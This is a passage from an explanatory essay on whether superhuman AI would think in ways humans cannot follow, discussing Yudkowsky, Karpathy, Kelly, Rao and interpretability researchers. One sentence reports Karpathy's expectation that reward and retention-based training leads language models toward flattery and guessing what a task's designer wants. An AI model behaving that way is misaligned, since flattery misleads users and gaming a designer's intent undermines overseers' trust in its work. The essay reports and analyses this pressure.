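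An engineer could also build senses that no animal has. In his early work, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could have a sense for program code. A person can see at a glance that a sofa blocks a door, without reasoning about coordinates, but a programmer looking at ten thousand lines of code has to work out that one part will interfere with another. An AI with a sense for code might notice the interference immediately.

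The new sense for code would make the AI think differently from people, and could make it a far better programmer. It is weaker evidence that people could not follow the results. Saunderson, who was blind, learned the facts of optics through language and mathematics, and a programmer can likewise confirm slowly what the AI noticed at once. People would be unable to follow the results only if some facts about code were accessible solely through the new sense.

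Yudkowsky also cited researchers' failure to build intelligence without senses as a reason to think that an AI would need senses of some kind. He admitted that this argument was too general, since it would equally suggest that an AI needs to walk on two legs. Language models that learned only from text have since weakened it further.

### Minds that evolution did not make

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, argues that minds differ because of what shaped them. He writes in *The space of minds* (2025) that animal minds come from a struggle to survive and reproduce, often among rivals and allies of the same species. This gave them fear, anger, curiosity, a drive for status and many mental mechanisms for dealing with one another. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then reward them for completing tasks, and choose between versions partly by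 how many people keep using them. Karpathy expects this to produce flattery and a habit of guessing what a task's designer wants.

He also thinks this explains why the models' abilities are so uneven. An animal faces many kinds of problem and may die if it fails at any of them, whereas a model that miscounts the letters in a word survives. The contrast is slightly overstated, because animals survive many failures, but it reasonably explains why selection would act against large gaps in an animal's abilities.

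Different pressures can lead to the same ideas. AlphaZero, for example, arrived at many human chess concepts on its own. If certain concepts are useful in the world, as some are in chess, minds with very different motives might share them. Karpathy adds that today's models are a muddled case because they still learn from human writing. His argument is strongest on motives and patterns of ability, and it bears less on whether a machine would have thoughts that people could not.

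Writers who call AI "alien" often leave it unclear what they mean. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate four possibilities. An AI might have greater abilities than people, or goals that people don't share. It might have ideas that people were unlikely to think of but could understand once they heard them. Or it might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Only this last possibility matches the strongest form of the view that superhuman intelligence would differ in kind. Pierucci and colleagues place *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, in the first group. Pachocki uses the phrase for a mind that arose by a different process from ours and surpasses people in some respects but not others.

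Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to take seriously the idea that AI models could use distinctions people can't express. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, and there are far more ways to divide a continuous range of internal states, so most of these divisions have no description. But a real model runs on a finite machine and can use only a limited number of divisions, and the argument would apply equally to the states of a human brain. The researchers accept that whether trained models actually use any such distinctions is an open question.

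They propose to look for one by experiment. Researchers could locate a pattern of activity in a model, strengthen or weaken it, and record what changes, without knowing what the pattern represents. If the pattern had reliable effects but every attempt to interpret it failed, it would still be only a candidate, because people can learn distinctions that their language lacks. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and English speakers easily learn the difference.

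### Whether intelligence lies on one scale

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, argued in the magazine in 2017 that the idea of superhuman intelligence rests on a mistake. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, so machines and people cannot be ranked on a single scale. He also argued that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He asked what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already close to the maximum. His position is closer to the difference view than it may seem, because he expects machines to think in other ways and denies only that those ways would be higher.

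He is probably right that no single number captures intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion and predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. But one mind can surpass another without a common scale. If a machine is better than every person at science, planning, persuasion and engineering, nobody has to weigh those skills against each other. The comparison becomes a matter of judgement only if people keep an advantage somewhere. Even then, a machine could surpass people at everything that affects who controls the world and remain worse at other things, as *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues.

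The same essay answers the point about trade-offs. Some limits on human brains come from biology and don't apply to a data centre. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on little energy, and nerve cells much smaller than ours would fire at random. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which would be surprising if each ability came at the expense of the rest.

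Other limits apply to any mind. A commenter on the essay gives the example of sorting. Any method that compares names two at a time needs about 8,500 comparisons to sort a thousand of them in the worst case. Such limits rule out unlimited intelligence, but they don't suggest that people are near the maximum.

The writer Venkatesh Rao makes a related complaint in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* about people who treat thinking a few moves ahead in a game as part of intelligence, then call a mind that thinks thirty moves ahead superintelligent. By that measure, he objects, a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead. This is a fair warning against treating one measurable skill as a measure of mind. But a timetable can't respond when a road closes, and the objection doesn't apply to a system that does well on thousands of unfamiliar problems. Rao also holds that talk of a super-mind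 makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that mind. That may matter for whether it has experiences, but people could fail to understand its proofs either way.

### If human thought is special-purpose

Even if human reasoning relies on faculties for space, balance, feeling and social life, we would need a further premise to determine whether a machine without them would think thoughts that we cannot.

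| | What the extension view must add | What the difference view must add |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought is special-purpose | Language and notation can turn any result into something that human faculties can handle | Some results resist every such translation, and a machine could reach them |
| Human thought is general-purpose | Notes, tools and time can make up for any lack of memory | Some results need more in mind at once than a person can manage, whatever the aids |

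The four-dimensional cube supports the view that superhuman intelligence would extend human thought. People can visualize only three spatial dimensions, but algebra restates problems about the cube in a form they can handle. This one success does not prove that every result can be translated this way. A defender of the view that superhuman intelligence would differ in kind would have to point to a result that cannot be translated, which is hard because someone may find a translation later.

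A machine can reach the same result as a person through a different kind of process, so a difference in process does not by itself show that its intelligence differs in kind. For example, a student may solve an equation by balancing both sides, while a program tries one number after another. Both arrive at 5, and the student can easily follow what the program did.

Those who think superhuman intelligence would extend human thought could also assume that machines will keep thinking with concepts they learned from people. This is plausible for language models that mainly imitate human text. It becomes less certain as developers train them more by reward, since rewarding correct answers does not require the reasoning to be human. If the assumption is true, superhuman AI might resemble human thought because it learned its concepts from people, even if other kinds of mind are possible.
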